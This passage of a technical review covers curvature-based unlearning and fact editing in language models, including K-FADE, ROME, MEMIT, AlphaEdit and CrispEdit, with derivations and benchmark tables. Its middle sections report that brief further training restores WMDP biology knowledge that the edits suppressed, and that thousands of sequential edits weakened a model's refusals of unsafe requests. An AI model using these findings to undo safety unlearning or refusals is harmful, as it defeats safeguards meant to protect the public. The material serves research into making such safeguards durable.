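| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| SOUL | $6\times10^{-14}$ | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

K-FADE has by far the highest forget quality of the unlearning methods, and its utility is close to that of retraining. But it scores only 0.52 on the retained authors, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. This is surprising because McKinney and colleagues estimated the curvature on the retained authors, so the constraint should have protected them most.

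A likely reason is that the fine-tuned model had memorised these answers. Tokens it predicted with near certainty would add little curvature, so the estimate would predict little harm from disturbing the answers, even though they belong to the retain set. The step may also have been too large for a second-order estimate to be accurate. Comparing the estimated and actual shifts on these answers at several step sizes would distinguish the two explanations.

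A model with high forget quality can still behave differently from the retrained model. When asked about the genre of a forgotten author, the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer, while K-FADE's model repeated fragments of the author's name. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that K-FADE makes answers about forgotten material much less fluent.

They also compared curvature estimates on a smaller model, Phi-1.5. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed similarly, so the eigenvalue correction made little difference here. Both clearly outperformed a diagonal estimate, which reached high forget quality only with much more damage. Interactions between weights therefore matter in practice. Fitting EK-FAC took about as long as retraining on the small fine-tuning set, but plain K-FAC was faster, and later forget sets can reuse the same factors.

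### What survives further training

McKinney and colleagues trained their edited WMDP models for another 200 steps on different kinds of text, and nearly all of the accuracy on the biology questions returned. For RMU and ELM, even ordinary Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text better than the other two, but not training on related documents. Training on unrelated text would not bring back knowledge that an edit had erased, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the weights, and the edits had mostly blocked the model from using it.

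They then tried adding the old edit a second time. If the original, unlearned and further-trained models have weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$, the repaired model is

$$\theta_{\text{tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}) .$$

Reapplying the original update lowered the biology score again, even for models trained directly on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's update worked better than RMU's or ELM's. A developer who controls the weights can therefore restore much of the suppression without computing a new update, but the method does not protect a model whose weights are public.

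The success of the second application suggests that the model still relied on many of the same directions after further training. But the low biology score could also come from general damage, since the update was computed for different weights. To use this result as evidence about where the knowledge is stored, one would need to measure the model's other abilities after the second application and compare the update with a random one that has the same estimated increase in loss.

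Later work shows that a curvature-based edit can also change a model more than necessary. Chen and colleagues follow their K-FAC-guided edit with a second stage of training, which brings the model's predictions on other text back towards those of the original model while enforcing a limit on the forgotten knowledge. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 68.4 percent on MMLU before the edit.

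| Version | Average WMDP accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature edit only | 29.2 | 57.9 |
| Edit and second stage | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| Edit and second stage without the limit | 44.6 | 64.8 |

The second stage recovered 5.9 points of general ability with no loss of forgetting, so that part of the damage was unnecessary. The last row suggests that some of the knowledge was still stored in the model, because without the limit, training towards the original model's predictions on other text brought back about half of the lost WMDP accuracy. The limit also made the forgetting more durable. After 32 steps of further training, the full method scored 70 percent on Chen and colleagues' measure of forgetting, compared with 48 percent for a version without the limit.

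### The engram estimator

In neuroscience, an engram is the physical trace of a memory in the brain. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, propose a formula for finding the equivalent in a neural network. It uses neither gradients nor labels. For each weight matrix $W$, they collect the activations $X^+$ that enter it on target data and the activations $X^-$ that enter it on reference data. They look for a part of the matrix, $W^+$, that accounts for the output on the target data but does almost nothing on the reference data. In least-squares form, one minimises

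$$\lVert(W-W^+)X^+\rVert^2+\lVert W^+X^-\rVert^2 .$$

Let $\Sigma^+=X^+X^{+\top}$ and $\Sigma^-=X^-X^{-\top}$ be the input covariances, without subtracting the mean. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(W^+-W)\Sigma^++W^+\Sigma^-=0$, and hence

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^\dagger .$$

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix along the directions that the data use and gives zero along the rest. Subtracting $W^+$ removes the engram. If ten image classes use an input direction equally, removing one class shrinks the matrix's response along that direction by 10 percent, whereas if only the target class uses the direction, the response disappears.

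The formula is a special case of the inverse-curvature update. K-FAC turns a gradient matrix $\Gamma$ into the update $G^{-1}\Gamma A^{-1}$. Take half the squared size of the layer's output on the target data, $\tfrac12\lVert WX^+\rVert^2$, as the quantity to reduce. Its gradient is $W\Sigma^+$. Now set the output factor to a multiple of the identity, $G=\sigma^2I$, and estimate the input factor from all $N$ inputs, $A=(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)/N$. The update becomes

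$$G^{-1}\Gamma A^{-1}=\frac{N}{\sigma^2}\,W\Sigma^+(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-)^\dagger=\frac{N}{\sigma^2}\,W^+ .$$

Removing the engram is therefore one K-FAC step, up to a constant, that treats every output direction as equally important. Kwon and colleagues justify this choice by saying that gradient information isn't available for a finished model. K-FADE obtains it from a finished model with a backward pass, so leaving it out saves computation but isn't necessary.

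The engram formula also has a different goal from K-FADE, which makes particular continuations less likely. The formula reduces a layer's entire response to the target inputs, regardless of the continuation. Because the target data also contribute to the input factor, the formula partly protects the directions it is meant to remove.

### Results on images and invented authors

Kwon and colleagues removed single classes from image classifiers and compared the edited networks with retrained ones. Their main score is 1 when the two networks have the same accuracy on the forgotten, retained and test images. On CIFAR-10, the formula scored 0.930 at full strength and 0.984 at the best strength found in a search, while the best other method scored 0.956. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.988 at full strength, and the best other method scored 0.980. Removing one CIFAR-100 class lowered accuracy on closely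 related classes by an average of 0.8 percentage points and left unrelated classes almost unchanged. In a network that reconstructs faces, removing the engram for glasses removed the glasses but left the rest of the face recognisable.

The language-model results are more mixed. Kwon and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on the ToFU task of forgetting 10 percent of the authors. Editing every matrix with the same strength gave an overall score of 0.70 out of 1. Editing each matrix in proportion to the relative size of its engram, $\lVert W^+\rVert/\lVert W\rVert$, raised the score to 0.82. This version removed exact wording better than any method they compared it with, and its forget quality corresponds to a p-value of about 0.86. But AltPO, which trains the model to prefer alternative answers, scored 0.95 overall.

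Most of the gap comes from the privacy score, which measures how hard it is to tell the edited model from a retrained one by the probabilities they assign to the forgotten text. The engram edit scored 0.65 and AltPO scored 0.95. The edit therefore left statistical signs of the forgotten authors even where the model no longer repeated their biographies. But it needs only one pass through the data, and it took about two minutes and roughly one thirtieth of the computation of gradient-based methods.

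### Testing the memory-trace claim

Kwon and colleagues require an engram to be specific to its target, to reproduce the network's internal response, to be necessary for the memory and to be sufficient to create it. Removing a class without harming others supports specificity and necessity. But the formula returns an "engram" for any group of inputs. Splitting the training data randomly in half gives nearly equal covariances, and each half's engram is about $W/2$. The engrams of any set of groups also add up to the original matrix along all directions that the data use. The ability to add and subtract engrams therefore follows from the algebra and is not evidence of how networks store memories.

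The selective loss of a class is more informative, because a random group would not produce it. It shows that different classes send different activations into the weights, and that an edit can weaken the response to one class separately. This is useful for editing, but it does not show that the method has found what the network stored when it learned the class.

ToFU allows a test of the stronger claim because the change in weights from fine-tuning is known exactly. Kwon and colleagues originally derived the formula for the change that learning made, $\Delta W$, but in practice they replace $\Delta W$ with the full trained weights, as if the weights had started at zero. When they used the actual fine-tuning change instead, the overall score fell from 0.82 to 0.45, and most of the exact wording came back. They attribute this to interactions between layers, since editing one layer changes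 the inputs to the next, and say the version based on $\Delta W$ would need layer-by-layer optimisation. They also concede that their formula identifies a functional component of the trained network and does not reconstruct what learning changed. By that account, the edit removes the model's general response to questions about an author, including abilities from pretraining and anything fine-tuning added.

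Sufficiency also needs a stricter test. Kwon and colleagues strengthened and combined facial features by adding engrams to a network that had already learned those features. Adding an engram to a network that had never learned the concept would show whether the engram can create the memory by itself.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the memory in the language model resides precisely in three types of matrix: the query and key matrices, which determine which positions the attention block reads from, and the gate matrices of the MLPs. The relative size of the engram was greatest in these three types. Editing only these gave an overall score of 0.82, the same as editing everything, while editing all the others gave 0.24.

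The comparison is confounded because the strength of each edit depended on the relative size of the engram. The matrices outside the three types therefore appear to have received weaker edits, which would make them look less important. A fair comparison would give every group an edit with the same effect on retained text. Query and key matrices also control what the model looks up, so changing them could block access to a fact stored elsewhere.

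K-FADE's ToFU result also counts against such a precise location. McKinney and colleagues reached a forget quality of 0.85 by changing only up and down matrices, which belong to the group that Kwon and colleagues found ineffective. The studies used different models and updates, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the best place to edit may depend on the method. Running both updates on the same model, with each set of matrices in turn, would test this.

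## Writing new facts without disturbing other abilities

Adding a fact to a trained model poses much the same problem as removing one. Many weight changes would produce the new answer, but most would also alter answers to other questions. Curvature offers a way to choose among these changes. The best-known editing methods already do this with one of K-FAC's two factors, the input factor $A$, although their inventors did not describe it in those terms.

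### A fact as a key and a value

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the down matrix $W$ of a single MLP. They treat $W$ as a store of key-value pairs. The key is the vector of input activations $k$, which identifies a subject, and the value is the output $Wk$, which carries the information the model retrieves about that subject. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME changes the value that $W$ returns for the Space Needle's key.

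ROME finds the key $k$ by running the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the activations at the last token of the name. It then uses gradient descent, with the weights fixed, to search for a value $v$ that would make the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues a phrase such as "The Space Needle is a". ROME then edits $W$ so that it maps $k$ to $v$ and maps other keys to nearly the same values as before.

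Let $r=v-Wk$ be the required change in the output. An edit $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta k=r$, and many edits do. ROME picks the one that changes the layer's output least on a sample of Wikipedia text. The average squared change on that sample is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}(\Delta A\Delta^\top),$$

where $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ is K-FAC's input factor.

### Why the output factor drops out

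ROME counts all output changes of the same size as equally harmful. K-FAC would weight them by the output factor $G$ and minimise $\mathrm{tr}(G\Delta A\Delta^\top)$ instead, which is twice the estimated shift in the model's predictions. Surprisingly, this gives the same edit. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\nu$ for the constraint $\Delta k=r$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2G\Delta A=\nu k^\top\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Delta=\tfrac12\,G^{-1}\nu\,k^\top A^{-1}.$$

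Multiplying by $k$ and using the constraint shows that $\tfrac12G^{-1}\nu=r/(k^\top A^{-1}k)$. Substituting this back removes $G$:

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(A^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top A^{-1}k}.$$

This is ROME's formula. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for several keys at once. The constraint fixes the layer's output for the key, so the only remaining choice is which other inputs trigger that output, and that choice depends only on $A$.

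For example, suppose that $A$ has eigenvalues $\mu=(4,\,0.25)$ and the key has a coordinate of 1 along each eigenvector. Then $k^\top A^{-1}k=4.25$, and the edit adds $(0.059a_1+0.941a_2)\,r$ to the output for an input with coordinates $a_1$ and $a_2$. About 94 percent of the new value therefore comes through the second direction, which ordinary text rarely uses. An edit that ignored $A$ would use both directions equally, and the mean-square change in the output on ordinary text would be 4.5 times as large.

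The output factor still affects the estimated harm, which is

$$\frac12\,\frac{r^\top G\,r}{k^\top A^{-1}k}.$$

Two facts with equally unusual keys can therefore differ greatly in what they cost, depending on the output change that each one needs.

### From one fact to thousands

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to many facts at once. Their version, MEMIT, stacks the new keys as the columns of $K$ and the required output changes as the columns of $R$. It then minimises the error on the new facts plus the disturbance to old ones, $\lVert\Delta K-R\rVert^2+c\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta A\Delta^\top)$, which gives

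$$\Delta=RK^\top(cA+KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly, while MEMIT allows some error so that the edit disturbs the model less.

For a single key, MEMIT's edit points in the same direction as ROME's but writes only a share $q/(c+q)$ of the requested change, where $q=k^\top A^{-1}k$. Over the sample used to estimate $A$, $q$ averages exactly the number of inputs to the matrix, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With a typical setting of $c=15{,}000$, a key typical of the sample would therefore receive roughly half of the requested change. MEMIT partly makes up for this by spreading each fact over several layers, six in GPT-J, and recalculating the remaining change before it edits the next layer.

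Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT by adding 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of factual questions, to GPT-J. The edited model gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time, and 89.7 percent when they rephrased the question. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 percent, down from 27.0 percent before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced that accuracy to 0.9 percent and kept only 21 percent of the new facts.

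MEMIT also breaks down when it adds facts in many successive rounds. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter rule to address this. It computes the eigenvectors of the key covariance from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and discards those with eigenvalues above 0.01. A projection matrix $P$ then confines each edit to the remaining directions. If the eigenvalues there were exactly zero, the edit would have no effect on the sampled keys. An extra term protects the keys of facts added in earlier rounds.

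For one key and no earlier edits, AlphaEdit's formula reduces to

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(Pk)^\top}{1+\lVert Pk\rVert^2}.$$

Here $P$ plays the role that $A^{-1}$ plays in ROME. The inverse gives more weight to directions the less they are used, whereas the projection allows some directions fully and blocks the rest. If the part of a key that the projection allows has a squared length of 0.1, the edit makes only 9 percent of the requested change, so strong protection can leave a fact mostly unwritten.

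Fang and colleagues made 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA-3-8B using CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. On GPT-J, however, MEMIT already reached 98.6 percent, so the size of the improvement depends on the model. AlphaEdit also lowered LLaMA-3-8B's score on neighbouring facts that should not have changed, from 89.5 to 67.9 percent. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and only approximately because of the cutoff. A neighbouring fact may have a key similar to the edited one, so the edit may affect it too.

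Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced these scores, with 99.3 percent for the new facts and 69.0 percent for the neighbouring ones. They could not reproduce the reported consistency of the edited model's longer answers, measuring 3.4 instead of 32.4. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance held steady through 3,000, the most in the original tests, and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened the model's general abilities and its refusals of unsafe requests. The protection therefore weakens over many edits, as one would expect if each round adds a small disturbance.

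### When the output factor matters

$G$ cancels only because the edit must satisfy $\Delta k=r$ exactly. Kwon and colleagues write that $G$ appears in the original derivations of MEMIT and AlphaEdit and then cancels, but both methods use unweighted squared errors from the start. Replacing MEMIT's disturbance term with $\mathrm{tr}(G\Delta A\Delta^\top)$ without changing its error term would keep $G$ in the solution. For a single key, the edit would achieve a share $q/(\lambda_i+q)$ of the requested change along output eigenvector $u_i$. With $q=4.25$ as in the example, that share is 98 percent where $\lambda_i=0.1$ and 30 percent where $\lambda_i=10$.

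The output factor also matters if nobody fixes the value in advance. Many different outputs could lead a model to answer "Paris", and some disturb other predictions less than others. Let $h$ be the gradient of the new answer's log-probability with respect to the layer's output, and require only that the edit raise that log-probability by a set amount, $h^\top r=b$. The cheapest output change is then proportional to $G^{-1}h$, and the whole edit is proportional to

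$$G^{-1}\,h\,k^\top A^{-1}.$$

This is the inverse-curvature update that K-FADE uses for unlearning, except that it makes a new answer more likely instead of making an old one less likely. ROME fixes $v$ before the edit's effect on other abilities is taken into account, so it cannot choose $v$ to reduce that effect.

### How CrispEdit uses both factors

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, let training find the new outputs and use both factors to restrict it. They start from a constrained problem:

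$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\theta,\theta_0)\le\varepsilon .$$

$L_{\text{edit}}$ is the loss on the new facts, $\theta_0$ holds the original weights, and $D$ measures how much the model has changed on a reference sample of text. Using the rise in loss on that sample would bring back the slope term, so Ikram and colleagues use a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the slope with respect to the model's scores $z$:

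$$D=\ell(z)-\ell(z_0)-\nabla\ell(z_0)^\top(z-z_0).$$

At the original weights, $D$ and its first derivative are both zero, and its second derivative is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix, whether or not training had converged. With softmax and cross-entropy, the terms that contain the correct token cancel, and $D$ becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. CrispEdit and K-FADE therefore limit the same quantity. $D$ penalises improvements as well as damage. For example, with two possible tokens, raising the probability of the right one from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss but still adds 0.02 to $D$.

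The constraint becomes practical through K-FAC. Ikram and colleagues estimate $A$ and $G$ on Wikipedia text for five down matrices, in layers 19 to 23 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They sort the curvature components as Merullo and colleagues did, but block the steepest ones, up to a share $\gamma$ of the curvature mass, and leave the flat ones open. Training on the new facts then proceeds as usual, except that the same kind of mask filters each gradient $Q$:

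$$Q_{\text{proj}}=U_G\left((U_G^\top Q\,U_A)\odot M\right)U_A^\top .$$

This time $M$ is 1 for the flat components and 0 for the steep ones. The same factors work for any number of later edits.

The filter does not enforce the limit $\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.7$, the allowed components still hold 30 percent of the curvature mass, so enough steps could do considerable harm. K-FADE instead scales its whole step to a chosen shift in predictions.

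The optimiser may weaken the restriction further. Ikram and colleagues list Adam as their optimiser, and their algorithm projects the gradient before it updates the weights. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, so if it does this after the projection, the resulting step can point outside the allowed directions. For instance, Adam's first step turns a gradient of $(1,\,0.1)$ into a step of nearly equal size in both weights. Projecting the final step as well would prevent this.

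### Adding facts in successive rounds

A second version, CrispEdit-Seq, handles facts that arrive over time. After each round, it estimates $A$ and $G$ on the facts it has just added and averages these estimates into the stored factors. In later rounds, it then aims to protect the earlier facts too, without keeping the earlier data.

This worked only when Ikram and colleagues computed the new factors over the question and answer together. When they used only the answer tokens, the share of successful edits fell from 71 to 12 percent, although the two runs also differed in the size of each round. They suspect the cause is that K-FAC treats tokens as independent. Another possible cause is that a freshly edited model predicts the new answers with near certainty, so the measured curvature for those facts would be low and the next round could overwrite them.

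### AlphaEdit's allowed directions are a subset

Ikram and colleagues prove that their constraint permits every edit that AlphaEdit permits, if both methods edit the same layer, use the same reference data and require exactly zero disturbance. An edit that satisfies $\Delta a=0$ for every reference activation leaves the layer's output, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged, so the Gauss–Newton curvature along that edit is zero. The reverse does not hold, because an edit may change the layer's output in a way that later layers do not pass on to the predictions.

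In K-FAC's terms, AlphaEdit allows only components with $\mu=0$, while CrispEdit also allows those with $\lambda=0$. If a tenth of each factor's eigenvalues were zero, AlphaEdit could use 10 percent of the components and CrispEdit 19 percent.

Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so both methods use cutoffs, and the proof no longer applies. A component with $\mu=0.005$ and $\lambda=1{,}000$ has a curvature of 5, and one with $\mu=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ has a curvature of 0.1. AlphaEdit's cutoff of 0.01 on $\mu$ allows the first component and blocks the second, while a cutoff of 1 on $\lambda\mu$ blocks the first and allows the second. The two methods therefore differ in both which components they allow and how many.

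### A test against the exact Hessian

To check whether K-FAC is accurate enough for this purpose, Ikram and colleagues used LeNet-5, an image network small enough for them to compute the Hessian. They trained it to 99 percent accuracy on handwritten digits, then trained it further on pictures of clothing while projecting each gradient away from directions that mattered for digits. They repeated this over a wide range of thresholds, taking the directions from five sources: the exact Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix, K-FAC, EK-FAC and the covariance of the activations alone.

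The Hessian gave the best combinations of accuracy on digits and clothing. The Gauss–Newton matrix came close, K-FAC and EK-FAC followed reasonably closely, and the activation covariance did clearly worse. A badly chosen threshold cannot explain the gap, because the comparison covers whole trade-off curves. The comparison is good evidence that the output factor helps when training is free to choose the outputs.

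The test is weaker evidence about rare content, because recognising digits uses directions that thousands of images share, and K-FAC estimates those directions best. Ikram and colleagues also recomputed the directions whenever the weights had moved by more than 25 percent, whereas the batch version for language models computes them once.

### Results on LLaMA-3-8B

For the main experiment, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits from each of the ZsRE, CounterFact and WikiBigEdit datasets. They let the edited model answer freely and had another language model judge whether the answer was right. The "with context" column gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt began with an instruction to answer a question, and the "without context" column gives the percentage for the bare question. The single-layer method is ordinary fine-tuning of one carefully chosen layer and does not use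 curvature.

| Edits and method | With context | Without context | MMLU | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, ZsRE questions | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | – |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| ZsRE, single layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 22 min |
| ZsRE, CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 37.5 | 5 h 56 min |
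| CounterFact, single layer | 61.1 | 10.9 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 15 min |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 3 min |
| WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 7 h 37 min |
| WikiBigEdit, single layer | 50.4 | 16.7 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 16 min |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 6 min |

CrispEdit wrote more facts than AlphaEdit in all three cases when the prompt supplied context, and it left MMLU and GSM8K scores almost unchanged. The GSM8K scores come from 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise, but AlphaEdit's losses of 15 to 36 points are too large to be noise. Under the same conditions, MEMIT made almost no successful edits and scored near chance on MMLU.

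Having the model generate its whole answer is a much harder test than the usual one, which supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens and checks only the next. Plain fine-tuning scored 99.1 percent on ZsRE under the usual test, but when the model generated the whole answer, it scored 46.8 percent with context and 9.9 percent without. In the sample outputs, the fine-tuned model often gave the right answer and then repeated it without stopping. CrispEdit's projection largely prevented this when the prompt supplied context, so preserving general abilities also made the edits more usable.

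When questions were asked without context, CrispEdit did much worse than AlphaEdit on two of the three datasets. On WikiBigEdit it answered 28.4 percent correctly, compared with 73.9 percent for AlphaEdit. A likely reason is that AlphaEdit ties each fact to the subject's name and averages the key over many random openings, which makes the fact less dependent on the rest of the prompt. CrispEdit trains on the question as a whole, so the new answer may depend on a particular form of prompt. Training on several forms of each question would test this.

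CrispEdit also disturbed related facts. On CounterFact, it lowered the score on neighbouring facts from 89.4 to 55.2 percent, while AlphaEdit lowered it to 69.1 percent. Broad exams such as MMLU do not reveal this kind of damage, and a single fact about a similar subject may hardly affect the average curvature.

It is less clear how much of the success comes from curvature. The single-layer method preserved MMLU and GSM8K equally well without curvature. The closest test of the output factor's value is a comparison with Adam-NSCL, an earlier method that filters gradients using only the activation covariance. Adam-NSCL wrote only 16.6 percent of the ZsRE facts and reduced GSM8K to 39.5 percent. Fine-tuning with no filter did less harm, leaving GSM8K at 50 percent, so the damage can't be explained only by the filter being too strict, although Ikram and colleagues describe this kind of constraint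 as too conservative. A fair comparison would use the same layers and optimiser for both filters and vary the thresholds, as in the LeNet test.

After 10,000 ZsRE edits, a model edited with CrispEdit still answered 77.4 percent of questions correctly with context, and its MMLU score had fallen by only one point. AlphaEdit had collapsed by then, which fits Suresh and Hariharan's finding that its performance declines after about 5,000 edits.

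CrispEdit's results were weaker on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 3,000 ZsRE edits, its reliability with context was 77.8 percent, but MMLU fell from 61.9 to 57.8 and an instruction-following test fell from 48.3 to 32.8. On WikiBigEdit, the single-layer method wrote 76.8 percent of the facts, compared with 62.9 percent for CrispEdit. The ICML 2026 version of *CrispEdit* adds tests of safety unlearning and reports an average loss of ability below 1 percent, but individual losses can be much larger, as they were on Qwen.

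### Threshold and sample size

The threshold $\gamma$ controls how much of the spectrum training may use. On ZsRE, reliability with context was 77.4 percent at $\gamma=0.5$, peaked at 80.5 percent at 0.7 and fell to 37.8 percent at 0.99, where few useful directions remained. General abilities barely changed across this range. But on CounterFact, only 45.5 percent of the edits succeeded at $\gamma=0.5$ and the GSM8K score dropped to 43.5 percent, while at $\gamma=0.9$ 79.4 percent of the edits succeeded and GSM8K was intact. The main experiment used settings at or near the best in these comparisons, which were run on the same 3,000 edits, so results on new facts might be somewhat worse.

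Surprisingly little reference text was needed. With $\gamma=0.9$ on ZsRE, ten samples gave a reliability of 53.6 percent and a GSM8K score of 57.5. With 100 samples, reliability rose to 74.2 percent and the GSM8K score to 75.0, and 100,000 samples brought no further gain. General abilities therefore seem to depend on a small set of directions that almost any text uses.

However, a hundred passages cannot cover most of what a model knows, so they may leave rare facts unprotected. The benchmarks in this experiment would hardly detect the loss of those facts. The Relations dataset would be a better test because it includes both common and rare facts.

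### Choosing the text that defines what to protect

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all estimate the covariance $A$ from Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or code. Kwon and colleagues tested whether this is why edited models lose those abilities first. They made 2,000 MEMIT edits to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, changing only the text used to estimate $A$. One version used a weighted mixture that matched the model's pretraining data. Another, Moir, used text the model had generated itself, starting each passage from one random token. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and all scores are percentages.

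| Text used for $A$ | New facts | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 77.3 | 39.0 | 59.2 |
| Wikipedia | 82.9 | 35.1 | 14.0 | 52.7 |
| Pretraining mixture | 78.7 | 48.5 | 23.7 | 55.1 |
| Model's own text | 76.7 | 48.3 | 26.8 | 54.8 |

Using broader text preserved more of the model's ability in mathematics and code, although its scores were still far below the original. The edits were also somewhat less successful, as expected, because they had to avoid more directions. Even the small share of mathematical text in the pretraining mixture may have been enough to mark some mathematical directions as used, though the mixture's web pages and code could also have helped.

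Kwon and colleagues suggest that self-written text works well because it reflects what the model tends to write after instruction training. In this table, however, self-written text does about as well as the pretraining mixture, so most of the gain over Wikipedia may come from variety. The random starting token is also meant to add variety. Without it, more than half of the passages began with the marker for an assistant's reply, and many continued with a stock opening such as "Certainly!".

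The gain was much larger on Qwen3-8B, which scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before editing. After AlphaEdit added 20,000 facts in one batch, the model scored 79.9 percent with Moir and 10.9 percent with Wikipedia. When training data are not public, self-written text is a practical substitute, since generating it takes about two hours per model.

These results seem to conflict with those of CrispEdit, which also relied on Wikipedia but preserved GSM8K performance. Possible explanations are that CrispEdit edits later layers, uses $G$, and stops training once the new facts have a low loss, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit aim for a fixed output change, however large. The single-layer method also preserved GSM8K performance without using any reference text, which suggests that the choice of layer or the gentler training matters. Running CrispEdit with self-written text would show whether its projection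 also benefits from better coverage.

### Keeping separately trained changes apart

K-FAC can also prevent interference before it happens. In task arithmetic, developers fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks and record each change in weights, $\tau$. Adding several of these changes to the original model should combine the skills, but each change tends to disturb the others. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty while training each task:

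$$\beta\sum_{t}w_t\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(G_t\,\tau A_t\,\tau^\top\right).$$

Here $\tau$ is the change to one weight matrix, $A_t$ and $G_t$ are that matrix's factors on another task $t$, $w_t$ weights the task by the size of its dataset, and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. The full penalty sums this term over the matrices. Teams can share factors instead of training data, but the factors are computed from that data and might reveal something about it.

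The output factor here comes from a squared-error loss, so the penalty measures how far the network's outputs move on the other task. Porrello and colleagues mostly train a linearised network, whose outputs change in exact proportion to changes in its weights. For such a network, the quadratic penalty is exact even for large changes, apart from the K-FAC approximation, whereas for ordinary networks it can become inaccurate when edits are large.

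Combining eight image-classification tasks in a small version of the vision model CLIP by simply adding each task's weight changes gave an average accuracy of 76.7 percent. A diagonal curvature penalty raised this to 80.1 percent, and K-FAC raised it to 85.8 percent. Separate models, one per task, averaged 90.9 percent. A method that used the other tasks' actual data reached 85.0 percent, so the K-FAC factors captured nearly all the relevant information in that data. On six language tasks with the model T5, K-FAC raised the average from 76.9 to 78.7 percent, but the method with access to the data reached 81.3 percent.

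Subtracting a change removes a skill. In the small CLIP model, subtraction with the penalty reduced average accuracy on the target tasks from 48.4 to 3.4 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 63.3 to 62.4 percent. Without the penalty, accuracy after subtraction was 9.3 percent on the target tasks and 60.5 percent on ImageNet.

Storing separate factors for every task takes more memory as tasks are added, so Porrello and colleagues also combined them into one averaged $A$ and one summed $G$. CrispEdit-Seq uses a similar shortcut. Combining the factors introduces an error, because their product pairs one task's inputs with another task's outputs, much as K-FAC assigns curvature to unused pairs. The effect on performance was small. The smallest vision model scored 85.8 percent instead of 86.5, and a larger one and T5 showed no loss.

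### Would the new facts survive removal of the flat components?

CrispEdit writes new facts into the same kind of components that Merullo and colleagues delete to suppress recitation. If someone applied CrispEdit and then the deletion to the same matrix, with the same factors and $\rho=\gamma$, the deletion would set every component that CrispEdit had used to zero. The result would be the same as deleting the flat components from the original matrix. The deletion would remove only part of a ROME edit. In the two-direction example, deleting the input direction with the smaller eigenvalue would remove 94 percent of the new value.

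Ikram and colleagues do not report applying such a removal to their edited models, and the algebra does not determine what would happen in practice. Merullo and colleagues changed gate and up matrices, while CrispEdit changes down matrices. Anyone applying the removal later would also re-estimate the factors from the edited model, probably on different text. If that text mentioned the new facts often enough, some of the facts' components could move above the threshold.

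One could test this by adding 3,000 facts with CrispEdit, estimating new factors on text that doesn't mention them, and removing the flat components from the down matrices at several thresholds. The new facts would be compared with facts from pretraining that the model originally recalled with the same confidence. If the new facts disappeared much sooner, CrispEdit would be storing facts in different directions from ordinary training. Its success would then show that flat directions can hold facts, but not that the model's existing facts are there. If both groups disappeared at the same rate, that would support the idea that training also stores such facts in flat directions, provided that random deletions causing the same rise in perplexity did less harm to both groups.

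## Whether location predicts where an edit works and lasts

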